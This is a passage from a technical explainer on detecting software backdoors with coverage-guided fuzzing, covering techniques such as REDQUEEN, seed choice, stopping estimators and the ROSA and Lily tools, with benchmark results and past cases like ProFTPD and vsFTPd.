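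Zalewski got a less impressive result when he gave AFL similar feedback. On programs that read JPEG and PNG images, the feedback made little difference in the first several hours, perhaps because it slowed them by about 15%. It helped slightly more when the seed wasn't an image. This makes sense if the feedback helps mainly when the fuzzer has to get past a difficult comparison, such as the check for a hard-coded trigger.

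### Copying the trigger from the comparison

A fuzzer can avoid most of this guessing by reading the values a program compares. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019), in *REDQUEEN*, observed that programs often take part of their input, change it very little or not at all, and compare it with a fixed value. Their fuzzer finds that part of the input and overwrites it with the fixed value.

In the sudo example, suppose the fuzzer has typed "test" as the password. It then takes these steps:

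1. It runs the program once, stopping at every comparison and every function call. One call receives the text "test" and the text "let_me_in".
2. It looks for "test" in the input.
3. It replaces "test" with "let_me_in" and runs the program again.
4. The new input reaches line 3 of the listing, which is a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it.

The program has to hold the fixed password in memory to compare it with the typed text, and the fuzzer reads it there without guessing any characters.

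Many processors store the bytes of a number in reverse order, so REDQUEEN tries each value with its bytes reversed, as well as in other encodings such as decimal digits. It also tries the value plus one and minus one, because it can't determine whether the program tests for "equal" or "less than".

The value REDQUEEN searches for may also occur in many places in the input. If a file consists mostly of zeros and the program compares a zero with something, there can be tens of thousands of candidates. REDQUEEN therefore first replaces as many bytes as it can with random ones, as long as the program still takes the same path. When it runs the program again, the compared value probably occurs only once in the input. Finding these replacements usually takes a few hundred runs.

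REDQUEEN does the slow, closely monitored run only once for each new input in the queue, so the millions of other runs proceed at normal speed. On a set of standard Linux tools, it reached the same coverage between 2 and 200 times faster than laf-intel and another improved version of AFL. It also found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs that other researchers had planted in test programs, plus 335 that were not on the list.

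Network packets and files often contain a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data, and programs reject inputs whose checksum is wrong. Almost any change to such an input makes the checksum wrong, so the search stalls at the check. REDQUEEN looks for comparisons that behave like checksum tests and temporarily alters the program so that they always succeed. When it finds a promising input, it corrects the checksum and confirms the result on the unaltered program. If it can't correct the checksum, it undoes the alteration.

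Neither this method nor comparison splitting gets past a cryptographic check such as the one in the xz backdoor.

AFL++ contains both techniques. In Kokkonis and colleagues' ten runs on the backdoored sudo, each started from the single seed "test", it found the trigger in six to twelve minutes. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues found in *AFL++* that each technique they tested sped up the search on some programs and slowed it on others. An auditor can therefore run several copies of the fuzzer with different settings. The copies regularly exchange inputs, so a discovery by one helps the rest.

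### Seeds aimed at part of the input

A good seed input passes the program's first checks. Inputs from a conformance suite are useful because the program accepts them, and together they reach most of the documented functions. The auditor can also give the fuzzer a dictionary, a list of words to insert at random. For a backdoor search, the dictionary should include the readable strings in the program itself, because a hard-coded trigger may be one of them.

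The Belkin router backdoor shows how much seeds can matter. Its trigger is a secret address in a web request. Kokkonis and colleagues tried two sets of seeds, giving AFL++ eight processor cores and eight hours per run.

| Seeds | Runs that reached the trigger |
|---|---|
| Standard examples for web servers from AFL++'s documentation | 0 of 10 |
| Bare requests that contain only an address | 7 of 10 |

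The fastest successful run took less than 18 minutes. A bare request probably worked better because it contains little besides the address, so more of the random changes alter the address. AFL++'s whitepaper gives a similar reason for keeping inputs small.

This result makes the method look somewhat better than it would in a real audit, because the researchers already knew that the trigger was in the address. An auditor of an unknown program wouldn't know where to look, so it makes sense to divide the input into parts and search each one separately. For a web server, one search could concentrate on addresses, another on header fields, and another on login data. Kokkonis and colleagues chose the address partly because it is a convenient place for a trigger, as is login data.

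### The harness

A fuzzer produces bytes, and something has to deliver them to the code under test. This is simple for sudo, which can read a password from its standard input. A library has no input of its own, so the auditor writes a harness, a small program that passes the bytes to one or more of the library's functions. The fuzzer can't reach library code that no harness calls, however long the search runs.

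Writing harnesses takes a lot of time and knowledge of the library, and recent work uses AI for much of it. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), AI agents start from a library's source code, compile it, prepare seeds and a dictionary, and write harnesses. After each limited run, they examine which code the search has not reached and revise the harnesses accordingly. If the program crashes, they check whether the library or the harness is at fault.

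Revising a harness based on coverage is a sensible way to search for backdoors, because a hidden function will be in the list of unreached code even though it isn't in the documentation. However, FuzzAgent looks for crashes, so an auditor would have to combine its harnesses with an oracle that can recognise a backdoor.

### Binaries, running time and repeated runs

When only the binary is available, AFL++ runs it in an emulator, which records jumps between memory addresses as an approximation of edges. AFL++ can still copy values from comparisons in the emulator, so an auditor without source code can still find a hard-coded password. Kokkonis and colleagues used this mode for all their tests. In three of their six parallel copies of AFL++, they also measured coverage inside the libraries the program calls, because a backdoor may be in them.

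Much of the time in each run is spent starting the program. AFL++ can start it once and then copy the waiting process for each input, which the whitepaper says usually makes fast programs 1.5 to 2 times faster. With some changes to the source code, one process can handle many inputs in a row, which can speed up fast programs about five times.

*Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a chapter from a University of Wisconsin textbook, says that fuzzing may give good results within an hour on a simple program but can take days or weeks on a complex one. Someone checking many versions of many programs can't fuzz each for weeks. *Raise or Check?* (2026) estimates the risk that a day's changes introduced a vulnerability and assigns extra fuzzing to the riskiest days. In simulations on data from 15 open-source projects, the most efficient strategy used about 92 fuzzing sessions for each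 vulnerability it found. The estimates are based on 968 reported vulnerabilities. If most of these were accidental, a low risk estimate is weak evidence that nobody planted a backdoor that day.

The search also depends heavily on chance, so the auditor should repeat it from the beginning. In Kokkonis and colleagues' tests on ProFTPD, the fastest run reached the trigger in four minutes, but four of the ten runs had not reached it after eight hours. If each eight-hour run has a 60% chance of success, three independent runs would all miss the trigger about 6% of the time, and five runs about 1% of the time.

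Repeating a run helps less if the seeds are wrong. All ten runs with the standard Belkin seeds failed. That would happen about 5% of the time even if each run had a 26% chance of success, so it doesn't prove that these seeds can never lead to the trigger. But after several failures, changing the seeds is likely to help more than another identical run.

### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google started, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious vulnerabilities in projects that had been in the service for years. These were ordinary bugs, but a backdoor in the same places would have been at least as hard to find.

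In December 2024, a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops and had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 harnesses. Some projects in OSS-Fuzz fail to compile there and so are not fuzzed, but developers may assume that a project is safe once it has joined.

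The PDF library Poppler looked much better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But the fuzzer apparently received no coverage feedback for the other libraries Poppler depends on, so that figure was a poor measure of how well they were tested. The document viewer Evince uses Poppler and also comes with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. The researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, which OSS-Fuzz's build did not include. An auditor should therefore check which files a coverage percentage refers to and compare them with what users install.

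New vulnerabilities were found in Exiv2, which reads and writes information stored in image files, after more than three years of fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to researchers concentrating on code that reads files and neglecting code that writes them.

Even code that has run many times can contain an undiscovered fault. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that divides by a number calculated from the request. A fuzzer had executed it 1,910 times without a failure, but the server crashes when one field is 4,312, because that makes the divisor zero. The coverage report marks the line with the division as fully tested. For such cases, its researcher recommends value coverage, which divides the possible values of an important variable into ranges and treats each range as a separate target to reach.

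GitHub recommends coverage above 90% before an auditor turns to more advanced techniques. This is a reasonable target for finding bugs, but a backdoor with an explicit comparison can depend on a single edge. In a program with 10,000 edges, a search could reach 99.99% of them and miss only the planted one, so the unreached edges matter more to the auditor than the percentage.

Some bugs appear only with an input of several gigabytes or a run lasting hours. Fuzzers usually limit input size and stop each run after a fraction of a second to keep the search fast. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for these bugs and recommends reading the code or analysing it with other tools.

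### When to stop

A fuzzer runs until someone stops it, and new discoveries become rarer as it runs. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of a simple policy of stopping when the search finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. An auditor can also estimate how likely the next input is to find something new.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to fuzzing. A biologist who has caught many insects in a forest can use it to estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet seen. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect and each path through the program to a species.

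Suppose the fuzzer has tried n inputs, independently and at random. Choose any one of them and ask whether its path would have been new if the fuzzer had tried that input last. It would have been if no other input took the same path. Let f₁ be the number of paths that occurred exactly once. The answer is then yes for f₁ of the n inputs, so the chance U that the next input takes a new path is approximately

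U ≈ f₁ / n

The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs to estimate the chance that the next input will take a new path. If 50 paths have occurred exactly once in 100 million inputs, about one input in two million will take a new path. At 10,000 inputs a second, that is one discovery every 200 seconds on average. In Böhme's example, a client requires the chance of finding a vulnerability to be below 10⁻⁸ per input. At that limit and the same speed, a discovery would take nearly three hours on average.

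The estimate becomes less accurate when the fuzzer counts edges, because one input can reach hundreds of new edges at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters a long, previously unvisited part of the program. There are then 1,021 edges that only one input has reached, so the formula gives 1,021/100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such edge. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100 = 0.03.

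They tested both methods on fuzzers that did not use coverage feedback. For the database program SQLite, the chance of a discovery fell below one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. The new method would have stopped the search after 7 minutes, and the old one after almost 6 hours.

Coverage feedback makes estimation harder because the fuzzer keeps changing what it tries. In Lee and Böhme's tests of coverage-guided searches, one existing estimator was typically more than 2,000 times too low. Their own method was typically about 30 times too high, which is a safer error because it leads to a longer search.

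*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on another proposal. The auditor waits until the number of edges seen once equals the number seen twice, estimates the total number of edges the search can reach, and continues until the search has reached that many.

Even a perfect estimate would not put an upper limit on the risk from a backdoor because, like the rule of three, it covers only the inputs that the fuzzer is likely to produce. Estimates of how much code remains undiscovered also depend on Böhme's hypothesis that the rare paths a search has found indicate what it has yet to find. This may hold for ordinary code, in which some paths are a little rarer than others, but the person who plants a backdoor chooses how rare its trigger is, and the rest of the program does not reveal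 that choice.

The estimates are still useful for deciding when to change the search. Once discoveries become rare, the auditor can try new seeds, another harness or different settings. When these no longer help, the auditor has to explain why the remaining edges were not reached. Some will be impossible to reach with any input, but *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that no method can decide this for every piece of code. Comparisons that the fuzzer met repeatedly but never passed are a good place to start, since the check for a hidden trigger that had defeated the search would be among them.

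## Recognising a backdoor that does not crash the program

If a fuzzer enters "let_me_in" into the backdoored sudo, it reports nothing unusual. It saves the password as a seed, as it does any input that reaches a new edge. In tests by Kokkonis and colleagues, AFL++ saved an average of 167 inputs for sudo and 11,631 for PHP's web server. The auditor must still identify which of these opened a backdoor.

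### The oracle problem

A tester who doesn't know the right result for an input can't easily tell whether the program's result is wrong. This is called the oracle problem. Fuzzers mostly avoid it by reporting crashes, because hardly any program is supposed to crash. Compilers can also insert checks called sanitizers, which stop the program when it misuses memory. Neither method catches the backdoor in sudo, because comparing two strings and changing a variable are legal operations.

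For *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and found that 63.9% contained no checks of their own and relied entirely on crashes. Only 18.9% tested whether the library worked correctly. With most of these harnesses, a fuzzer could trigger a backdoor that does not crash the program many times and report nothing.

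The compression library C-Blosc2 has a harness that does test correctness. It calculates the checksum of some data in one go, then again piece by piece, and stops the program if the two results differ, so nobody has to know the right checksum in advance. Testers call this kind of rule about how several results must relate to each other a metamorphic relation. A search for backdoors can use one too, because an auditor rarely knows exactly what a program should do with every input but can expect it to treat similar inputs similarly.

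### What WEASEL left to the analyst

In 2013, Schuster and Holz introduced *WEASEL*, a tool for finding backdoors in server programs. As Kokkonis and colleagues describe it, WEASEL generates inputs from the specification of a protocol such as FTP, which transfers files. It sends these inputs to the server and records which code runs, then uses the recordings to identify the functions that process commands and those that grant access. Hidden commands and password bypasses are likely to involve these functions, so an analyst can ignore much of the rest of the program.

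An analyst who can read machine code then has to disassemble the functions WEASEL identifies, list the system and library calls in them, and decide whether any are suspicious. WEASEL also works only on programs that follow a known protocol, and it detects only the two kinds of backdoor just mentioned. *Finding backdoors with fuzzing*, by Marcozzi, Kokkonis and Zacchiroli, reports that WEASEL and three similar tools have not been maintained for years.

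### Comparing an input with its nearest relative

ROSA, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, combines AFL++ with an oracle based on input families. A family is a set of inputs that the program's specification treats as similar, so they take similar paths through the code and have similar effects outside the program. The metamorphic relation is that any two inputs from one family should have similar effects. If they don't, one of them may have triggered a backdoor. ROSA is designed to give the auditor an input that triggers the suspicious behaviour and a list of the system calls that make it suspicious.

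ROSA measures the effect by the types of system call a run makes. It ignores the calls' order, number and arguments, such as the name of the file a program opens.

For a given user and command, sudo has two families of input. Correct passwords make it run the command, and wrong passwords make it print an error message. "let_me_in" is a wrong password that makes sudo run the command, so it breaks the relation between input family and behaviour.

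An auditor could define those two families by hand. But sudo also accepts many options, users and commands, and each combination may need a family of its own. ROSA therefore doesn't try to list the families. For each new input, it finds a known input that ran almost the same code and assumes that the two are related. The work has two phases:

1. The fuzzer runs for a short time, one minute in the main experiments. ROSA keeps one input for each distinct combination of edges and records the system calls it made. These are the representative inputs. ROSA treats them all as harmless, because a well-hidden trigger is unlikely to turn up so soon.
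2. The fuzzer runs again for several hours. ROSA compares each new input with the representative whose edges are most similar, and reports the new input if their system calls differ.

ROSA does not need a list of input families in the first phase because two inputs that take exactly the same edges belong to the same family by definition. Keeping one of them is enough.

### The distance calculation

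ROSA measures similarity by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two rows of zeros and ones differ. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate it with a program that has four edges and can make three types of system call: `read` (read data), `kill` (send a signal to a process) and `open` (open a file). In the table, a 1 means the run took that edge or made that call.

| Input | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 | `read` | `kill` | `open` |
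|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Representative A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Representative B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ROSA first compares the edges:

distance from the new input to A = 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2

distance from the new input to B = 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3

A is nearer, so ROSA compares the new input's system calls with A's:

distance from the new input to A = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

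ROSA reports any distance above zero. Here the new input makes a `read` call and A doesn't. If A and B were equally near, ROSA would report the input only when its calls differed from both.

In their conference slides, Kokkonis and colleagues apply the same steps to a simplified sudo with four edges. A slash marks a line break in the typed text.

| Typed text | Phase | Edges | System calls | Nearest representative | Difference in calls |
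|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: aaa | 1 | 1 | `read`, `write` | – | – |
| B: a/a | 1 | 1, 3 | `read`, `write` | – | – |
| C: //a | 2 | 3 | `read`, `write` | B, at distance 1 | 0 |
| D: let_me_in/a | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | `read`, `write`, `clone`, `execve` | B, at distance 1 | 2 |

Input C makes the program follow a combination of edges that the first phase hadn't seen, but it has the same effect as B, so ROSA treats it as safe. Input D makes the program use two extra types of system call. `clone` creates a new process and `execve` starts another program in it, which is how sudo runs a command.

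The comparison depends on the first phase containing no successful login. If one of the seeds were the real password, its run would also call `clone` and `execve`, and after the password check it would go through almost the same code as a run with the trigger. That run would probably be D's nearest representative, and ROSA would report no difference. Kokkonis and colleagues never gave the fuzzer the real password. An auditor who takes seeds from a conformance suite should likewise remove any valid passwords before testing a login.

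A fuzzer tends to trigger the same behaviour repeatedly. ROSA therefore omits a report if an earlier one has the same difference in system calls and the same representative. This cut the number of reports about tenfold and did not cause ROSA to miss any backdoors in the tests.

### Missing families and a contaminated baseline

The first phase may be too short to find every family, which can cause false alarms. For example, the fuzzer may not send a file server a valid rename command in the first minute. When it sends one later, the nearest representative belongs to another family and makes different calls, so ROSA reports a harmless command. Kokkonis and colleagues call this problem "family subsampling".

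The trigger may also end up among the representatives, because the first phase runs too long or the fuzzer finds the trigger early by chance. Later inputs that trigger the backdoor can then match that representative and look normal. This is called backdoor contamination, and it can make ROSA miss a backdoor that the fuzzer has reached. ROSA may still detect the backdoor if later inputs use the trigger differently. The trigger in sudo, for example, works with many combinations of options, and the first phase is unlikely to have tried it with all of them. For an untried combination, the nearest representative may still be an ordinary wrong password, which would let ROSA notice the difference.

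Kokkonis and colleagues tried first phases of between 30 seconds and 20 minutes, with 180 runs for each length. Longer phases left fewer inputs to inspect but made more runs fail. Even in the worst cases, 72% of the runs found the backdoor and an auditor had to inspect about seven inputs. The team chose one minute because it considered a missed backdoor worse than some extra inspection.

With a one-minute first phase, the trigger got into the baseline in 10 of 180 runs (5.56%). ROSA still found the backdoor in all ten, because at least some of the later triggering inputs matched a clean representative. But one minute won't suit every program. In sudo, all ten runs found the trigger in less than 12 minutes, so a 20-minute first phase would probably have included it. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write that the length has to be carefully calibrated for each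 program, fuzzer configuration and computer, whereas the original paper found every tested length acceptable.

An auditor can't calibrate the length of the first phase by checking how often ROSA finds the backdoor, because nobody knows whether there is one. The auditor can instead repeat the search with two or three different lengths. A short first phase produces more false alarms but leaves less chance of contamination, and a longer one can help explain some of those alarms.

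### Seventeen backdoors to test against

To evaluate ROSA, Kokkonis and colleagues had to collect backdoors themselves, because earlier researchers had each used their own small set and some of the programs no longer existed. They investigated 15 reports of real backdoors. They couldn't obtain the program in four cases, and in two others the program depended on libraries and devices they couldn't replace. One supposed backdoor turned out to be harmless. They also left out xz because its cryptographic check stops a fuzzer. That left seven authentic backdoors: the four older router backdoors from Belkin, D-Link, Linksys and Tenda, and those in PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd.

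ROSA's developers added ten synthetic backdoors. One is the sudo example. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted the other nine in programs from an existing fuzzing benchmark, and the developers searched these programs without knowing how the backdoors worked. In the sound library libsndfile, the planted code encrypts the user's home directory. In the PDF library Poppler, a secret character in a comment makes the program run a command.

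The ROSARUM benchmark contains two altered versions of each program. One has the working backdoor, and the other prints a marker where the backdoor would activate. Researchers can use the marker to check whether an input reached the trigger. If a backdoor goes undetected, they can then tell whether the fuzzer never produced the trigger or the oracle failed to report it.

Each of the 17 programs got ten runs of eight hours on eight processor cores. Ten more runs used the second set of Belkin seeds described earlier, for a total of 180. Of these, 156 (87%) found the backdoor. The first detection took about an hour and a half on average, with each program weighted equally. The table shows eight of the programs.

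| Program | Failed runs out of 10 | Fastest detection | Slowest detection | Inputs to inspect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys network service | 0 | 1 min | 2 min | 1 |
| vsFTPd | 0 | 3 min | 11 min | 4 |
| sudo | 0 | 6 min | 12 min | 1 |
| SQLite | 0 | 33 min | 2 h 43 min | 26 |
| PHP web server | 1 | 25 min | not within 8 h | 8 |
| ProFTPD | 4 | 4 min | not within 8 h | 8 |
| Lua, a programming language | 1 | 51 min | not within 8 h | 12 |
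| libsndfile | 3 | 2 h 21 min | not within 8 h | 12 |

In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer had not reached the trigger. ROSA reported the backdoor in every run where the fuzzer did reach it. Ten of the failures came from Belkin with the standard web-server seeds, and the other 14 were spread over six set-ups. To improve these results, an auditor would have to improve the search, for instance with better seeds or more computing time.

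All ten sudo runs succeeded, taking eight minutes on average. The fastest ProFTPD run was quicker than the fastest sudo run, but four ProFTPD runs failed. In the sudo test, the fuzzer only had to replace the seed "test" with the trigger. In ProFTPD, the trigger is a particular argument to one command in a longer exchange with the server. AFL++ kept an average of 2,995 inputs for ProFTPD, about 18 times as many as for sudo, and had to divide its time among them. This probably explains much of the difference, and why luck mattered more for ProFTPD.

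ROSA is also slow. At the open-source conference FOSDEM in 2026, Kokkonis said that the Belkin search takes about four hours, mostly because of emulation. ROSA only supports Linux programs for x86 processors, which most PCs use, so the team had to adapt six of the collected programs before trying to test them. Someone auditing a router with another type of processor would also have to adapt its software first.

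### How many reports an auditor has to read

An auditor would have had to inspect an average of about seven inputs per program, which would take about a quarter of an hour at roughly two minutes each. At the same speed, reading all 4,705 inputs that AFL++ kept for SQLite would have taken 157 hours, while reading the 26 that remained would have taken less than one.

Seven isn't the number of false alarms. For a successful run, Kokkonis and colleagues calculated how many reported inputs someone must pick at random to have a 95% chance of including one that triggers the backdoor. Suppose a run produces ten reports and four of them contain the trigger. The chance of picking only false alarms is then:

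after 4 picks: (6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 7%

after 5 picks: (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ≈ 2%

This run would count as five inputs to inspect, although it has six false alarms.

In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know how many reports contain a trigger. Usually none will, and the auditor then has to read them all. The benchmark provides little evidence about this case because every program in it has a backdoor. The best evidence comes from the ten failed Belkin runs, in which the fuzzer never reached the trigger and every report was a false alarm. Each run produced between two and six reports, which is encouraging, but all ten runs tested the same program.

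### Vetting a report from ProFTPD

According to Dark Reading's *Open-Source Project Server Hacked, Software Rigged With Backdoor Trojan*, the attackers who planted the ProFTPD backdoor probably entered the project's server through an unpatched vulnerability in its FTP software. They then replaced the source code with a backdoored version. Mondoo's *CVE-2010-20103* dates the altered archive of version 1.3.3c to between November 28 and December 2, 2010. On a server built from that archive, anyone who sent the hidden command could run programs as root without logging in.

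ROSA's report on this program consists of a suspicious input, its nearest representative, and the types of system call that differ. The auditor runs the program again with each input under strace, a Linux tool that prints a program's system calls. The auditor sets strace to show only the types named in the report. With the suspicious input, it prints these calls, which the table gives in order:

| System call | Effect |
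|---|---|
| `clone3(...)` | Creates a new process |
| `setuid(0)` | Gives the process root's user identity |
| `setgid(0)` | Gives it root's group identity |
| `execve("/bin/sh", ...)` | Starts a command shell in it |

The auditor now has the arguments, which ROSA ignored. User ID 0 is root on Unix, and `/bin/sh` is a shell, a program that runs the commands it receives. A file server has no reason to open a root shell for a visitor who hasn't logged in. The input is 14 lines long and includes a request for help on a nonsensical topic. The auditor can remove the other lines one at a time, rerunning the program after each removal, to find out which ones the backdoor needs.

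Sudo exists to start other programs as root, so `clone` and `execve` are normal for it. They are suspicious here only because the fuzzer never had a valid password. Vetting therefore requires someone who knows what the program is supposed to do and what the fuzzer was given.

A false alarm often has a more ordinary explanation. If the only difference is a `read` call, as in the small example above, strace may show the program reading its own configuration file. The auditor should still check which file was read and why this input caused the read. Reading a configuration file is harmless in itself, but a server that then sends the file's contents to a stranger may have a backdoor.

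### How much repeated runs help

Let m be the chance that one run misses the backdoor. If n runs are independent and each has the same chance, the chance that they all miss is

m × m × … × m = mⁿ

To bring this below a chosen limit α, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln α / ln m

ProFTPD's four failures in ten runs suggest that m, the chance that a single run misses the backdoor, is about 0.4. To keep the chance that every run misses it below 5%, the auditor needs four runs, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.4 ≈ 3.3. All four would miss it about 2.6% of the time.

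Ten runs give only a rough estimate of m. A standard 95% confidence interval for four failures in ten runs is 12% to 74%. If m were 74%, the auditor would need ten runs instead of four. For a program that may or may not contain a backdoor, the auditor has no record of successes and failures from which to estimate m.

Runs are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next, so each run has to start again from the original seeds with new random numbers. Copies of the fuzzer that exchange inputs count as one run. The formula also requires m to be the same for every run. An average from the benchmark is therefore unsuitable, because the failures were concentrated in a few programs. That average, 24 failures in 180 runs or 13%, would suggest that three runs miss a backdoor only 0.24% of the time. The next table treats each set-up's observed share of failures as its true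 chance of a miss.

| Runs | All miss in ProFTPD | All miss, using 13% for every program | All miss, calculated for each set-up and then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 16% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.24% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.004% | 5.6% |

The last column stops falling at about 5.6%, or one in 18, because one of the 18 set-ups, Belkin with the standard seeds, never found its backdoor.

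Five eight-hour runs on eight cores take 320 core-hours. Testing a router with 200 programs this way would take 64,000 core-hours, or about six weeks on a 64-core machine. In slides from January 2026, Kokkonis and colleagues describe the purpose more narrowly as checking the entry points of firmware, the programs that receive data from outside. Starting there makes sense because a remote attacker has to send the trigger to one of these programs.

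### What 17 cases can support

The oracle missed none of 17 backdoors. If these were a random sample of all backdoors that a fuzzer can reach, then by the rule of three the share the oracle misses would be below about 3/17, or 18%. The 156 successful runs don't lower that limit much, because ten runs on one program mostly repeat the same test of the oracle.

The backdoors aren't a random sample either. The seven authentic backdoors are ones that somebody had already discovered and that the team could obtain and run. Most of the synthetic ones run a command or damage files. An image library normally has no reason to start another program, so a planted command in libpng stands out in the library's system calls. Someone who wanted to avoid detection might choose a less conspicuous payload. The benchmark is still the largest yet used for such tools, and the *ROSA ICSE'25 artifact repository*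 (2025) contains what other researchers need to repeat the evaluation.

ROSA can also find payloads that use only common system calls, as several backdoors in the benchmark do. It detected them because it compares an input with its nearest representative rather than a general list of dangerous calls. Opening a file is normal for a web server, for example, but suspicious if closely related requests don't cause it.

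ROSA's oracle misses a backdoor whose runs always make the same types of call as their nearest representatives. For example, if a web server opens and sends a file for every valid request, a backdoor could make it send a private file instead of a public one. Only the file's name would differ, and ROSA doesn't compare names. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced backdoor could escape the oracle, but expect it would need more elaborate code, which people would be more likely to notice.

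An auditor can also compare some arguments, such as file and program names. This would probably produce more false alarms, since harmless requests also open different files. Comparing them only for a few sensitive locations, such as the password file, may be enough.

Another approach is to write a relation that the particular program must satisfy. In the D-Link case, the web server skipped the password check for one browser name, so a suitable relation would be that changing only the browser name must never turn a refused request into an accepted one. A harness could send each request twice, with different browser names, and compare the responses. If the fuzzer tried the right name, this would expose the bypass even if both runs made identical system calls.

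Writing such relations takes time, but language models may be able to do some of it. Qian and colleagues had three models propose relations for ten existing harnesses. The models produced 3,475, of which 77.3% were applicable. They then built the relations into new harnesses, and 6,228 of the 12,351 attempts were valid. In three hours of fuzzing, the valid harnesses reached 18.7% more edges on average than the originals. The experiment was about ordinary bugs, so it doesn't show how many backdoors the relations would catch. Since about half of the new harnesses were invalid, an auditor would have to check them before relying on a run that reported nothing.

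A program may also behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored. An audience member at FOSDEM said that hidden backdoors often check for tracing tools. ROSA records system calls inside the emulator and doesn't use strace until the vetting stage, so a check for strace alone wouldn't affect the search. Kokkonis accepted that such checks are a limitation, but said that none of the real backdoors the team had studied used them. If a reported difference disappears under strace, the auditor should compare the result with the emulator's record before dismissing it as a false alarm.

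## Checking every commit and release

Developers record each change to a program's source code as a commit and periodically publish the accumulated commits as a release. Either can introduce a backdoor, so a program needs checking again after an audit. Many projects run automatic tests on every commit, which is called continuous integration (CI). Some also fuzz each commit, usually for about ten minutes, but only to look for crashes. ROSA doesn't fit into such a short check because, as Marcozzi and Kokkonis point out, it produces false alarms and can need a lot of testing time.

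### What the old version adds

An auditor with two versions of a program can run the same input on both. Suppose a fuzzer sends a web server a request that claims to be hundreds of terabytes long. The server refuses it and makes an unusual set of system calls. With only one version, the auditor would have to find out why. If the old version does the same, the latest change didn't cause this behavior and the auditor can move on.

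Inputs saved while fuzzing the old version also make a cleaner baseline. The fuzzer can't have saved any of them for reaching the backdoor's code, because that code didn't exist yet. One of them could contain the trigger by coincidence, but this is unlikely.

The comparison can't find a backdoor that was already in the earlier version. Both versions react to the trigger in the same way, so the auditor dismisses the input, as with the oversized request. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest auditing a project once with ROSA and comparing versions from then on. If the first audit misses a backdoor, the later comparisons will miss it too.

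Companies have become interested in similar comparisons. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on an industry meeting about supply-chain security, describes a proposal to tell reviewers when a new version of a package gains abilities, such as starting processes or using the network.

### How Lily checks a change

Lily is a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues that compares two versions by fuzzing. It describes each run by its profile, the set of system call types the program made. The check has six steps:

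1. AFL++ fuzzes the current version once and saves its seeds. Each later check inherits the seeds from the check before it.
2. When a change arrives, Lily runs the *new* version on the inherited seeds and records the profiles. These form the baseline.
3. AFL++ fuzzes the new version for ten minutes.
4. Lily runs the new version on each input that AFL++ saved and looks for the resulting profile in the baseline. If it finds an exact match, it treats the input as safe.
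5. Otherwise it runs the old version on the same input. If the old version produces the same profile, the input is safe. If not, Lily raises an alarm.
6. Lily traces the suspicious system calls back to the changed lines of code.

Let N(x) and O(x) be the profiles of the new and old versions on input x, and let B be the set of profiles in the baseline. Lily raises an alarm when

N(x) ∉ B and O(x) ≠ N(x)

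The first condition means the behaviour is atypical of the new version, and the second means the old version didn't show it. The table gives an example of each combination for a web server.

| Example | Atypical of the new version? | Absent from the old version? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary page request | no | no | safe |
| An ordinary request, after an update that logs every request | no | yes | safe |
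| A request of impossible length | yes | no | safe |
| A request that opens a planted shell | yes | yes | alarm |

The second row shows why Lily computes the baseline on the new version. If the update makes the server open a log file on every request, all the profiles change, including those in the baseline. A baseline from the old version would make every request look atypical.

Lily accepts a match with any profile in the baseline, not just the nearest relative's, so it can miss a backdoor that ROSA would report. Keeping valid passwords out of the seeds is therefore even more important than with ROSA.

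To trace an alarm, Lily records which changed lines the suspicious input ran. It then uses a debugger to find the lines that led to the suspicious system calls. If any lines are in both sets, the report shows only those lines, along with the input and its profile so that a maintainer can repeat the run.

### From 1,407 changed lines to seven

In 2011 someone replaced the vsFTPd archive on the project's download site with a backdoored copy. A server built from it opened a root shell to the network whenever a username contained the smiley `:)`. In the mailing-list exchange *vsftpd download backdoored*, Moore (2011) and another security researcher used the timestamps on a copy of the archive to date the replacement to between June 30 and July 1. *Popular FTP package download tarball poisoned* (Leyden, 2011) reports that the archive stayed online for about three days and had an invalid signature.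 Anyone who checked the signature could have noticed the problem without testing the program. The payload was not obfuscated, according to vsFTPd's author, Chris Evans, quoted in Threatpost's *Vsftpd FTP Server Download Site Compromised*.

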